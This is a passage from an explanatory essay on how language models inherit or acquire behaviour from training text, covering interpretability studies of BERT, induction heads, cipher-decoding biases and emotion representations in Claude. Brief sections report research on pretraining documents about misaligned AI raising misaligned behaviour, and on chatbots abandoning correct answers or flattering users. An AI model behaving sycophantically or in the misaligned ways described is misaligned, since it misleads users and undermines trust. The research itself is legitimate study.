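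He gives three reasons why such a roundabout process works for language models. First, the prediction error is a very informative measure of what the model can do. Second, written language is easier to predict than, for example, a robot's movements, in which tiny differences soon have large effects. Third, there is an enormous amount of text. The abilities also come integrated, because each is useful for prediction only in combination with the rest.

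Researchers can tell a learned skill from a copied pattern by changing a problem so that familiar wording no longer leads to the right answer. Nolfi cites a test in which GPT-4 solved 95% of 40 classic problems about characters with false beliefs. He also cites Tomer Ullman, who showed in 2023 that trivial alterations to such problems could make language models fail, so success on the standard problems was weak evidence of the skill. These results concern old models, but the method is still sound. A model that still solves problems after such alterations, including kinds of alteration that nobody has written about, has probably learned more than the wording.

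However, being able to predict fear is different from feeling it. A novelist can calmly work out what a terrified character would do. Nolfi himself thinks that language models lack values and desires of their own, and that passive training on text can't give them any, although prompts and post-training can make them act like a chosen person. Indirect acquisition therefore explains abilities better than drives. An explanation of why a chatbot acts as if it were afraid must also cover why it applies its knowledge of frightened people to the character it calls "I". That requires combining the skill version with the role-play version, and the two are compatible.

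A skill that a model learns from human writing is an adaptation of the model, and human evolution explains only why the skill helped to predict that writing. Similarly, an error in reasoning that the model copied from people may have been a by-product of human evolution, but training kept it in the model because it helped to predict what people wrote.

### Changing the training text

The most direct way to test whether models inherit behaviour from text is to alter the training text and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text in which AI systems behave well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against what people want, made the models' behaviour notably worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned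 behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between models and people, because Tice and colleagues controlled the training text. It also fits the role-play version particularly well, because the added documents described what AI systems do and the models then behaved more like those systems. We would expect less change from a model that merely repeated the most common human behaviour.

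But the experiment does not show that models inherit evolved human traits, because Tice and colleagues added artificial documents about machines, and the inheritance account is mainly about ordinary writing by and about people. Dalla Riva's small models recognised correctly paired brackets only when their training code contained brackets. This supports the same general principle, but brackets have even less to do with human evolution.

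One way to test whether the biases in retold stories come from human writing would be to remove text about threats, train a new model and repeat the experiment. But a model trained without text about injuries might drop the warning about sprained ankles because it lacked the information that they hurt, rather than because it had not picked up a human interest in danger. A better experiment would keep the facts and change only how people in the text react to them. They would pass warnings on in one version, and ignore them and change the subject in the other. If the model trained on the second version dropped the warnings but could still explain the danger, the training text would be the likely cause.

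Nolfi cites 2023 work by Korbak and colleagues as showing that more examples of unwanted behaviour in pretraining can help later fine-tuning suppress that behaviour. This need not contradict Tice and colleagues, because a model may learn from the same text both how to behave badly and how to recognise bad behaviour, and later training can build on either.

### The objection from post-training

The main objection to the inheritance account is that post-training can create behaviour rare in human writing. For example, Yao and colleagues found that chatbots give up a correct answer when challenged more often than text predictors do. The hopeful rewriting of anxious posts may be another example. If rewards can produce or reverse a tendency, the human past may explain little about the finished chatbot.

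Defenders can reply that reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model writes. If a certain kind of reply has a one-in-a-million chance, the model will probably never write one in several thousand attempts, so there will be nothing to reward. Because the model first learned from human writing, that writing strongly affects which behaviours post-training can favour.

This is a good answer, but it explains less than it may seem to. Suppose training did find the rare reply, and each round multiplied its odds by ten. A reply that started at odds of one to a million would then make up half of the model's replies after six rounds. Human writing would explain why the model could give that reply at all, but the reward would explain why this chatbot gives in so often when its base model rarely did.

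Models can also pick up human preferences through the reward, when it is based on people's ratings. If raters like agreement for reasons that go back to life in small groups, training on their ratings can pass that preference to the model even where the text does not. The inheritance account then covers ratings as well as writing, but it also depends on what raters prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for agreement varied a great deal from one set of ratings to another.

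Neither reply works as well for training on tasks with checkable answers. Nolfi expects a model trained only to predict human writing not to develop abilities unknown to people, because human abilities are enough to understand human writing. Such a model could still outperform any single person by combining the skills of many. Nolfi contrasts this with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies that no human player had known. When a language model tries out solutions to mathematics problems and training strengthens those that work, it learns partly as AlphaZero did. It may produce a new sequence of steps, each of which a human author could have written. If a habit formed this way has no precedent in human writing or in raters' judgements, its explanation has to come from the task and the reward.

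## Telling an adaptation from a by-product in a trained network

One can think of a plausible reason why training might have rewarded almost any habit, but that reason may be false. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint about their own field. They argued that colleagues divided animals into separate traits, invented an advantage for each one, and replaced any story that failed with another of the same kind. Critics call such explanations just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump.

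Naomi Saphra makes a similar charge against research on neural networks in her essay *Interpretability Creationism*. Researchers often find a pattern inside a trained model that makes sense to them and conclude that the model relies on it. But the pattern may be a vestige, or a side effect of training comparable to junk DNA. For example, some language models represent two words more similarly if the words are close together in the grammar of a sentence. This may be because the models have learned grammar, but grammatical neighbours such as "football" and "match" also occur together very often, so a model that had learned only which words occur together might show the same pattern.

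Biologists have found ways to test their explanations of why traits evolved, and Saphra describes one case in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs carry swirls and speckles unique to each mother. Scientists first thought the markings were camouflage, but Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in prinias' nests. Several kinds of evidence now support him. The parasites' favourite hosts lay eggs with more distinctive individual markings than other birds do, and markings are more elaborate on continents where parasites have been around for longer. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs gradually lose their markings. This last finding is especially strong evidence because the trait fades after its supposed cause disappears.

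### Three tests

Researchers who study networks can go further than most biologists, because they can repeat the whole history with one thing changed. Suppose they suspect that some internal structure is responsible for an ability. They can run three tests:

- *Timing.* They check whether the structure appears when the ability does. If the ability comes first, the structure can't have produced it. If the two arrive together, the structure may be the cause, but some third change may also have produced both.
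- *Prevention.* They train the network again while stopping the structure from forming. If the ability suffers, training needed the structure at some stage, unless the intervention did other damage.
- *Removal.* They switch the structure off in the finished network. If the ability survives, the network no longer needs the structure or has a spare copy. If the ability fails, either the network uses the structure or switching it off upset other parts.

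Prevention and removal are most informative together:

| Does prevention harm the ability? | Does removal harm it? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An adaptation that is still in use |
| Yes | No | A vestige |
| No | Yes | One of several ways to do the job, on which the rest of the network came to depend |
| No | No | A by-product |

Even two positive results do not prove that a structure is an adaptation. The error should also fall while the structure forms, which the timing test can check.

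### Attention to grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-wrote, reports the timing and prevention tests on BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words in a passage instead of predicting the next one. BERT contains *attention heads*, components that control how much information each word receives from every other word. After training, some heads specialise in grammar. In "The bird builds nests", one head links "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another links it to its object, "nests". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

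Earlier evidence that the structure matters was mixed. One team had shown in 2019 that the grammar of a sentence can be recovered from these heads. Another had found that removing specialised heads from a finished model harmed performance more than removing other heads. But across 25 BERT models trained from different random starts, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar or at predicting words. Saphra suggests that the models may have differed too little for an effect to show.

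The timing test gave a clearer result. In three training runs, the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the prediction error fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Just after the structure levelled off, the models began to improve on a grammar test, in which they had to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one.

For the prevention test, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. They also tried rewarding such attention. These were the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs each:

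| Training | Prediction error | Score on the grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout made the models worse at both tasks. An error of 1.77 corresponds to a typical probability of 17% for the hidden word, and an error of 2.02 to one of 13%. But guessing would give 50% on the grammar test, so the suppressed models still learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Promoting the structure made both it and the grammatical ability appear earlier, but the models ended up much worse at predicting words, so more of a useful structure is not always better.

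Syntactic attention structure thus looks like an adaptation, because the error fell as it formed and both preventing and removing it did harm. However, the penalty used to prevent it applied to any attention between linked words. This may have cut the models off from the most informative words in the sentence, whether or not specialised heads were the only way to use them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that BERT needs this flow of information than that it needs the heads.

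### Units that respond to one class

The image-classifying units that respond strongly to cats and little else have a more complicated history. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how selective a unit is by comparing its average activity for its favourite class, $a$, with its average activity for all other classes, $b$:

$$S = \frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

A unit that responds equally to everything has a selectivity score of 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. A unit three times as active for cats as for other things scores 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the average score to the training objective to lower or raise selectivity while a network learned.

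In one network, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12 the network was as accurate as one whose selectivity was left alone, and accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. A second network lost no measurable accuracy until average selectivity had dropped from 0.22 to 0.07. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in both networks, eventually to about 25% in the first. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to combinations of units, but even the most selective combinations had become less selective.

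Earlier researchers had often found that switching off selective units in trained networks did little harm. Leavitt and Morcos warn that this is weak evidence by itself, because several units may do the same job and compensate for one another. But preventing selective units from forming during training was also harmless, and together the two results suggest that the units are a by-product.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, reached a different conclusion in a follow-up, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, which used a larger network trained on more images. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell over the next few passes, but not to zero. Switching off selective units did more damage in this early period than later. Suppressing selectivity from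 the start left the network significantly less accurate, while suppressing it from the fifth pass onward made little difference.

This is what we would expect of a vestige. However, at every stage, switching off randomly chosen units in these layers did more damage than switching off selective ones, so the selective units were never the most important. It is also unclear how the selective units helped. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network behaves almost like a much simpler one early in training, so its later layers can reuse the earlier layers' crude predictions of the class.

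The two papers also report different effects of suppression from the start, which helped one of the smaller networks and harmed the larger one. The same kind of unit may therefore be a vestige in one network and a hindrance in another. In the last layers of the larger network, which name the class, selective units remained important throughout.

### Training histories of language models

These tests are harder to run on large language models. Preventing a trait from developing requires a second training run, and developers rarely publish snapshots from the middle of the first. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that researchers even more rarely see more than one run of a large model. Most of the evidence is therefore about timing.

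The best-known case is the *induction head*, a mechanism that uses at least two attention heads to continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" comes up again, the mechanism raises the probability of "Lovelace". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Before the change, using earlier text lowered the error by less than 0.15, which multiplies the probability of the right token by at most 1.16. Afterwards it lowered the error by about 0.4, which multiplies that probability by about 1.5.

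An induction head needs the output of another head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model cannot form one. One-layer models therefore provide a crude version of the prevention test, though they also lack much else that deeper models have.

More recent research by Kendiukhov follows the circuits that store facts. It reports that a model training on new facts first forms a rough and inefficient circuit whose connections keep changing. The layout then settles, and further training makes the circuit work better. The model learns new facts more easily when they relate to facts it has already learned. The circuit's gradual improvement resembles that of an adaptation, but a record of how the circuit changed does not show which of its connections the model needs. Some may be left over from the rough early version.

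The evidence on flattery has the same gap. The early-forming directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in OLMo 3 can affect its behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model needed them during training. Such a direction may have helped the model predict how flatterers write, or it may have formed alongside something else that did. To tell which, researchers would have to retrain the model with the direction suppressed and see whether it got worse at predicting flattering text.

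### Competition between solutions

A network can often solve a task in several ways, so another question is why training settled on the one it did. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this in small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. On a clock, five hours after ten is three, because the count starts again at twelve. The networks added numbers this way, with a larger number $p$ in place of twelve.

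Such a network can solve the task by arranging the numbers around a circle and adding angles. It places the number $t$ at the angle $2\pi kt/p$, where $k$ is a whole number. If $k$ is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, and other values of $k$ give other orders. When $p$ is 59, there are 29 different circles. The random starting weights contain a faint trace of all 29, but usually only three to five remain after training, and the rest shrink to almost nothing.

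Circles that started out stronger were more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of 10 random starting arrangements of the numbers, varying the other starting conditions. The correlation between a circle's starting strength and its survival rate was 0.85. A circle they strengthened by hand far beyond the others almost always survived, and one they weakened enough rarely did. Circles whose strength held up best in the first few training steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using both measures, taken at the fourth step, predicted with 83.8% accuracy which circles would survive.

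The circles also share a limited resource, as Garson's theory of function requires. More circles survived when the network had more numbers to represent each input. When training did not shrink the weights at each step, all the circles survived, but the network failed on sums it had not been trained on.

"Fittest" is nevertheless a misleading word for the winning circles. When $p$ is a prime number such as 59, changing $k$ only relabels the numbers, so in principle every circle is equally good for addition. Selection for lower error explains why the network has circles at all, but which circles it has is largely due to luck in the starting weights, which gave some a head start.

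Nor do the circles only compete. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one, the network could not do the task. With two circles the error was still high, and with three it was close to zero. To describe these relations, they first tried equations like those that ecologists use for predators and prey, but small errors accumulated until the predictions broke down. A simpler equation worked better:

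$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j + b_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of circle $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. Circle $j$ hinders the growth of circle $i$ if $\alpha_{ij}$ is negative and helps it if $\alpha_{ij}$ is positive. Ding and colleagues point out that theory already predicts simple equations like these for very wide networks, so the good fit is not special evidence for the comparison with ecology. The method also requires knowing all the candidate solutions in advance, which nobody does for a language model.

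### Solutions that are easy to reach

A network may also favour one solution over another because of *simplicity bias*, the tendency to learn simple rules first. A simple rule that has already removed most of the error may persist even if another would have worked as well or better. Saphra ran into this problem as a student, when she trained networks on informal social media posts. She told Quanta Magazine that an easy task early in training is "poison" for larger models, though it had seemed natural to start with tidy newspaper text and move on to the posts later.

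Chen and colleagues found signs of simplicity bias in BERT. When they suppressed syntactic attention, a different strategy emerged after about 6,000 steps, well before the grammatical one usually appears. It seems to have used the whole passage more evenly, depending less on how close words were to the hidden one. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave the models some of the benefits of both strategies. Their error at step 100,000 was 1.75 instead of 1.77, which means they typically assigned the hidden word a probability about 2% higher in relative terms. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

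The order of events mattered more when the suppression lasted longer. If Chen and colleagues lifted it after the alternative strategy was established, the sudden rise in syntactic attention did not occur. The models performed worst when the suppression was lifted while that strategy was emerging.

The claim that a solution prevailed because it was simple can also be a just-so story, if the only evidence of its simplicity is that it prevailed. Chen and colleagues avoid this by measuring complexity separately, for instance by how many dimensions the model's internal representations effectively occupy. This number fell steeply just before syntactic attention appeared, which fits the idea that syntactic attention is a simple solution.

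How easily training reaches a solution and how much that solution improves the score are partly separate influences, much like the metric and the force in Frank's equation. One way to separate them is to take away a solution's head start. A rival should then replace a solution that succeeded only because it came early, while a solution that also helps more than its rivals should return. Syntactic attention in BERT did return after a brief suppression, appearing sooner and rising more sharply than usual. Its success therefore doesn't seem to depend only on a head start, whereas the success of a particular circle in clock arithmetic largely does.

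### Predictions from the training objective

Another way to answer the charge of storytelling is to derive a prediction that could fail and test it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) do this for language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. They follow the example of research on animals such as Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later. It should therefore remember places better than related birds that rely less on hidden seeds, and experiments with scrub jays confirmed this.

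The corresponding problem for a language model is to predict internet text. From this, McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

- Models will do better at common tasks than at rare tasks that are equally complex.
- Models will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if probability is irrelevant to the task.
- The probability of the input will matter too, but less than the probability of the answer.

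The reason for expecting an effect of the answer's probability comes from Bayes' rule. Given an input $x$, the best answer $y$ is the one that maximises

$$P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

Suppose $x$ is a message in code. For a model that knew the code perfectly, $P(x \mid y)$ would be zero for every answer except the right one, and $P(y)$ would not matter. With imperfect knowledge, several answers remain possible. If the right answer fits the code 100 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more probable as English, the product $P(x \mid y)P(y)$ is ten times larger for the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should look as if they carried out this calculation, not that they actually do.

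"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including a *shift cipher*, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of shuffled words. Both models also did much better with a shift of 13, which some online forums use to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2, which is about 60 times rarer in internet text.

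The wrong answers are also revealing. With the rare shift of 12, GPT-4 should have written "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but a poor match for the code.

The results also supported the other predictions. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. A vague claim that models do better on familiar text would not have predicted that the probability of the answer matters more than that of the input.

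A model's leaning towards probable text is an adaptation to pretraining, because it lowers prediction error. The failures at decoding are a by-product of that leaning. McCoy and colleagues compare them to human back pain, which may come partly from walking upright with a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. They also cite Gould and Lewontin's paper as a warning, and do not expect every property of a model to have an explanation of this kind.

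The results support explaining a model's behaviour by what its training rewarded, though any procedure that fitted a network to internet text would lead to the same predictions.

### Ciphers and reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early test of what happens to this leaning when the training changes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems step by step before answering. If the selection explanation is right, o1 should do better on such tasks than earlier models, but it should still show traces of ordinary pretraining if it went through that too.

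McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on how probable the decoded message was. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For instance, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though the rarer second-letter task took far more tokens. A difference in accuracy returned on harder problems, such as sorting a list in which every word began with the letter *i*, where o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

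This test is less demanding than the original. An account that cites two kinds of training can explain any success by the reasoning training and any failure by pretraining. It would be more convincing if researchers correctly predicted how far the leaning would weaken when they varied the amount of each kind.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the leaning could survive in o1. It might affect the model as it writes each step, or it might affect which answer the model chooses, because a probable sentence seems more plausible. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, but DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, displayed its own. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test in which R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but kept questioning its answer because the result "does not make sense in English", which looks like the second way. R1 then failed to encode a text with a shift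 of 3, although its intermediate steps were right. The correct output of an encoding task is gibberish, so the leaning would make this failure more likely, but it is only one example.

Other cipher tests are harder to interpret. In *CipherBank* (2025), all the models, including R1, often got names wrong and made reasoning errors with two of the ciphers. A reader can rarely guess a name from its context, so a model that relies on probable text should find names difficult. *CipherBank* attributes the errors to weaknesses in handling symbols and tracking long sequences, and a count of errors by type is not enough to choose between these explanations.

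*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) has a cleaner design. It gives two small models random strings of letters and has them choose which cipher shift produced each one. Every shift is equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model. If a cipher's frequency in internet text shapes the models' guesses, they should prefer a shift of 13.

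The models o1 and R1 are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current systems can do. If a newer model decodes every message correctly, researchers will need to give it harder messages or count the tokens it uses to find out whether it still leans towards probable text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the problem by running a short computer program, which would decode improbable messages as reliably as probable ones. Perfect accuracy would then show only that the program works, and the model might still lean towards probable text whenever it answered without one.

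## Whether text prediction builds structures like those of evolved minds

When a chatbot reasons or sounds afraid, its network may contain something that does the same job as the mechanism in people, or it may only produce the same appearance. Biology has examples of both kinds of resemblance. Octopuses and humans both have eyes in which a lens focuses light on a retina. Their last common ancestor had no such eye, so the two lineages developed it separately, which biologists call convergence. Some butterflies have round markings on their wings that look like eyes but don't work as eyes.

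### What counts as a similar structure

Similar output is not enough, as the butterfly's wing shows. A structure in a network is *analogous* to one in an evolved mind only if it meets three conditions:

- *Information.* Both structures carry the same information, such as how near a danger is.
- *Causal role.* Altering the structure in the network changes behaviour in much the same way as altering the biological one.
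- *Demand.* Training kept the structure because it solves a problem like the one that the biological structure solves.

The first condition is easy to overinterpret, because researchers can often read a quantity from a network's activations that the network doesn't use. Similarly, the shadows in a photograph contain enough information to estimate the time of day, although the camera doesn't make that estimate. To check whether the network uses the quantity, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

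The third condition separates convergence from copying. The ancestors of the octopus could not learn from vertebrates, but a language model learns from text written by people, whose minds are the ones it is being compared with. If the model contains something like fear, it may have developed because it was useful for the same reason as in animals, or because an accurate representation of fear helps predict what frightened people write.

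### The distinctions that training text rewards

Dalla Riva proves a theorem about the information a model must keep. He uses *world state* to mean whatever is true of the situation a text is about. Suppose a woman in a story hears a noise downstairs, and the story has already shown whether she is frightened or calm. The two states are equally common, and the next word is either "hid" or "called". The probability of "hid" is 0.9 if she is frightened and 0.1 if she is calm.

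A model that keeps the two states apart can give these probabilities. If it merges them, it must make the same prediction for both, and the best it can do is 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, which give the error in bits, its average error is then $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$. For the model that keeps them apart, the average error is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 .$$

Merging the two states therefore costs about 0.53 bits. In general, Dalla Riva splits the lowest error that a model can reach into two parts:

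$$L^* = H(Y\mid C,W) + I(Y;W\mid C,X).$$

Here $Y$ is the next token, $C$ is the context, $W$ is the world state, and $X$ records only which group of merged states $W$ belongs to. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the world state. The second is how much merging states worsens the model's predictions, and it is zero exactly when the model merges only states that make no difference to the next token in the contexts it trains on.

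How much merging the two states increases the prediction loss also depends on how often the distinction matters. If contexts like the one in the story make up 1% of the training text, merging adds only about 0.005 bits per token on average. If training also favours simple networks, for example by shrinking the weights, a distinction that reduces the loss so little may not survive. Dalla Riva predicts that such pressure removes the least useful distinctions first. The finished model would then do worse with users who often write about frightened people. If half of their contexts depended on the distinction, merging would add 0.27 bits per token.

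Natural selection can give rare situations more weight than pretraining does. A gazelle meets a lion on few days of its life, but a single mistake on one of those days can kill it. Pretraining gives a word in a life-or-death scene no more weight than any other word. The pressure to retain the ability to make a distinction may therefore differ greatly between an animal and a model, even when both encounter that distinction.

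Dalla Riva's theorem also implies that a model cannot learn from text alone about differences in the world that do not affect the probability of any word in any context. For example, two faces might be so alike that no description could separate them, although someone who saw both could tell them apart. Such cases may be rarer than they seem, because text can include measurements that nobody could make by eye. More often, the training text probably leaves out a distinction that language could express, and more varied text can supply it.

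No prompt, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, can make a model with fixed weights distinguish two states that it responds to identically in every context. A prompt only selects among the distinctions the model can already make. Further training can add new ones because it changes the weights.

The theorem builds on a debate about whether evolved perception is accurate. As Dalla Riva recounts, Hoffman and colleagues showed in 2015 that selection for a single task generally favours perception that misrepresents the world, and Berke and colleagues found in simulations in 2022 that selection for many tasks has the opposite effect. Text prediction is like selection for many tasks, since each context sets a slightly different one. Dalla Riva also checked his formula on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating the language of the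 text as the world state. As he added contexts, the number of language groups that prediction could tell apart rose from one to five, and the loss from merging matched the formula.

But the theorem describes the best possible predictor and does not show that gradient descent will find it. It also constrains little about the network's internal structure, because two states count as merged if the model makes the same predictions for both. A table listing the right probabilities for every context would satisfy the theorem without containing any structure resembling fear. Real networks have far too few weights to store such a table, so they must use something more compact. That is a good reason to look for internal structure, but only experiments on the network can show what the structure is and whether it works like a human one.

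### Whether networks converge on one another

Different networks that face the same demand might develop the same internal organisation. Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea in 2024, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks grow more capable and learn more tasks, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, partly because networks tend towards simple solutions. If that were right, brains might be converging on the same model, and similarities between networks and brains would be unsurprising.

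According to Dalla Riva, Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that much of the apparent agreement between networks is an artefact of their scale. The remaining agreement is mostly local. Networks tend to have the same items as close neighbours, but their overall arrangements match much less, just as two maps can both show Lyon near Geneva but have differently shaped continents.

Local agreement is compatible with Dalla Riva's theorem, which specifies the states a model must distinguish but not how it must arrange them. But it is much weaker support for the idea that prediction leads every system to the same internal organisation. A claim that a network resembles a brain needs evidence about the particular structure being compared.

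### Counting characters without seeing them

Old emails, court rulings and computer code often break each line at a fixed width. A person can see where the margin is, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, so to predict the line breaks it has to learn how many characters each token contains and keep a running total. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

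In one example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42. The next word is the name of a chemical element. "Tin" fits because it would bring the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model writes "tin" on the same line but starts a new one before "aluminum".

Gurnee and colleagues found ten *features*, directions in the model's activations, that respond to the position in the line. One is active from about the 35th to the 55th character and another from about the 45th to the 65th. They compare these features to place cells, brain cells in mice and other mammals that become active when the animal is in a particular place. The ranges get wider further along the line, much as an animal's sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers.

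To see how the features fit together, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each of 150 positions. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would take up far too much of the network's capacity.

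The model has another such curve for the width of the line. Attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that the two match when a certain number of characters remain. Each head covers a different range, and together the heads estimate the distance to the margin. The model then compares this distance with the length of the word it is about to write.

Two experiments showed that the model uses this structure. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that contains the curve, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks, while its other predictions hardly changed. When they replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with another, its prediction of where the line would break changed. They also constructed "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting.

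It is hard to see how the model could have copied this structure from people. Human writing contains line breaks but not the internal curves, and the people who typed those lines could see the page. But the model and a mouse face a similar demand, since both need to track a position and notice when a boundary is near. This is the clearest case of convergence among the similarities between Claude models and brains discussed in this section.

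However, the similarity to biological representations may reflect a good way for any system to store a position, rather than anything specific to animals. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the features to units in image networks that detect curves, and they report similar geometry for other ordered quantities. They claim only that the representations are like biological ones in some ways and reflect the constraints of a language model in others.

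Neuroscientists have already disputed how much such likenesses mean in the case of grid cells, which become active at regularly spaced points across an animal's surroundings. Several teams trained networks to track their position while moving, found units with similar patterns, and concluded that the task itself favours grid cells. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained many such networks with different settings. Most learned the task, but grid-like units appeared only under particular design choices, including how the researchers encoded the positions the network had to report. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that the units appear reliably under exactly the conditions their theory had predicted.

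Both sides accept that the task alone does not guarantee grid cells, but they disagree about whether we can learn anything about animals from the extra conditions. The counting features are less open to this criticism, because nobody specified how Claude should encode a position and its training only required it to predict the next token. The criticism still suggests checking whether the curve also appears in language models with quite different designs, as it should if it comes from the demands of the task.

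### Emotion concepts

Emotion is much closer than counting to what most people mean by a mind. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each with a character who felt that emotion. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over that word's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the activations for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

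The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. A message from a user who has lost their savings and received an eviction notice activates the "desperate" direction without containing the word. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the number in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, the emotion directions activated differently for safe and dangerous doses.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by asking the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to score low.

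The researchers then added an emotion direction to the activations while the model read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being preferred over another would be preferred about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. The directions also affect how often the model flatters users, so its sycophancy depends at least partly on representations of emotion.

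Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions". They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they warn that its mechanisms may be quite different from those in the brain. For instance, they found no persistent activity that represents the chatbot's own emotional state. The directions represent whichever emotion matters at a given point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the chatbot. The model can still track somebody's mood by using earlier tokens.

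*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these results with the functions of emotion in animals and finds only partial agreement. An animal's emotions reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation. Claude's emotion directions change what it writes but do not produce this kind of reorganisation. The paper also points out that the brain pattern for a given human emotion varies, whereas Claude seems to have one consistent pattern for each emotion.

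The second objection is weaker than it looks, because averaging 1,200 stories would produce a single direction for each word even if the model represented fear of heights and fear of failure quite differently. The steering experiments show that the averaged direction has an effect, but not that the model has only one kind of fear. The objection about causal role is more serious, because it concerns what emotions do.

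Evolution and text prediction also make different demands. Fear helps an animal escape, while Claude's representation of fear first helped it predict text about frightened people. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the model learned to represent emotions such as desperation because this helps it predict desperate characters, and it later draws on this knowledge to play the assistant.

The model had to build its own representation of emotion, because text contains angry words and deeds but no activations to copy. But the links in that representation, such as those between eviction and desperation and between desperation and rash choices, come from people. In that sense it is an internal model of human emotion that also influences the chatbot's behaviour. This is more than surface imitation, though it falls short of a structure analogous to those of evolved minds.

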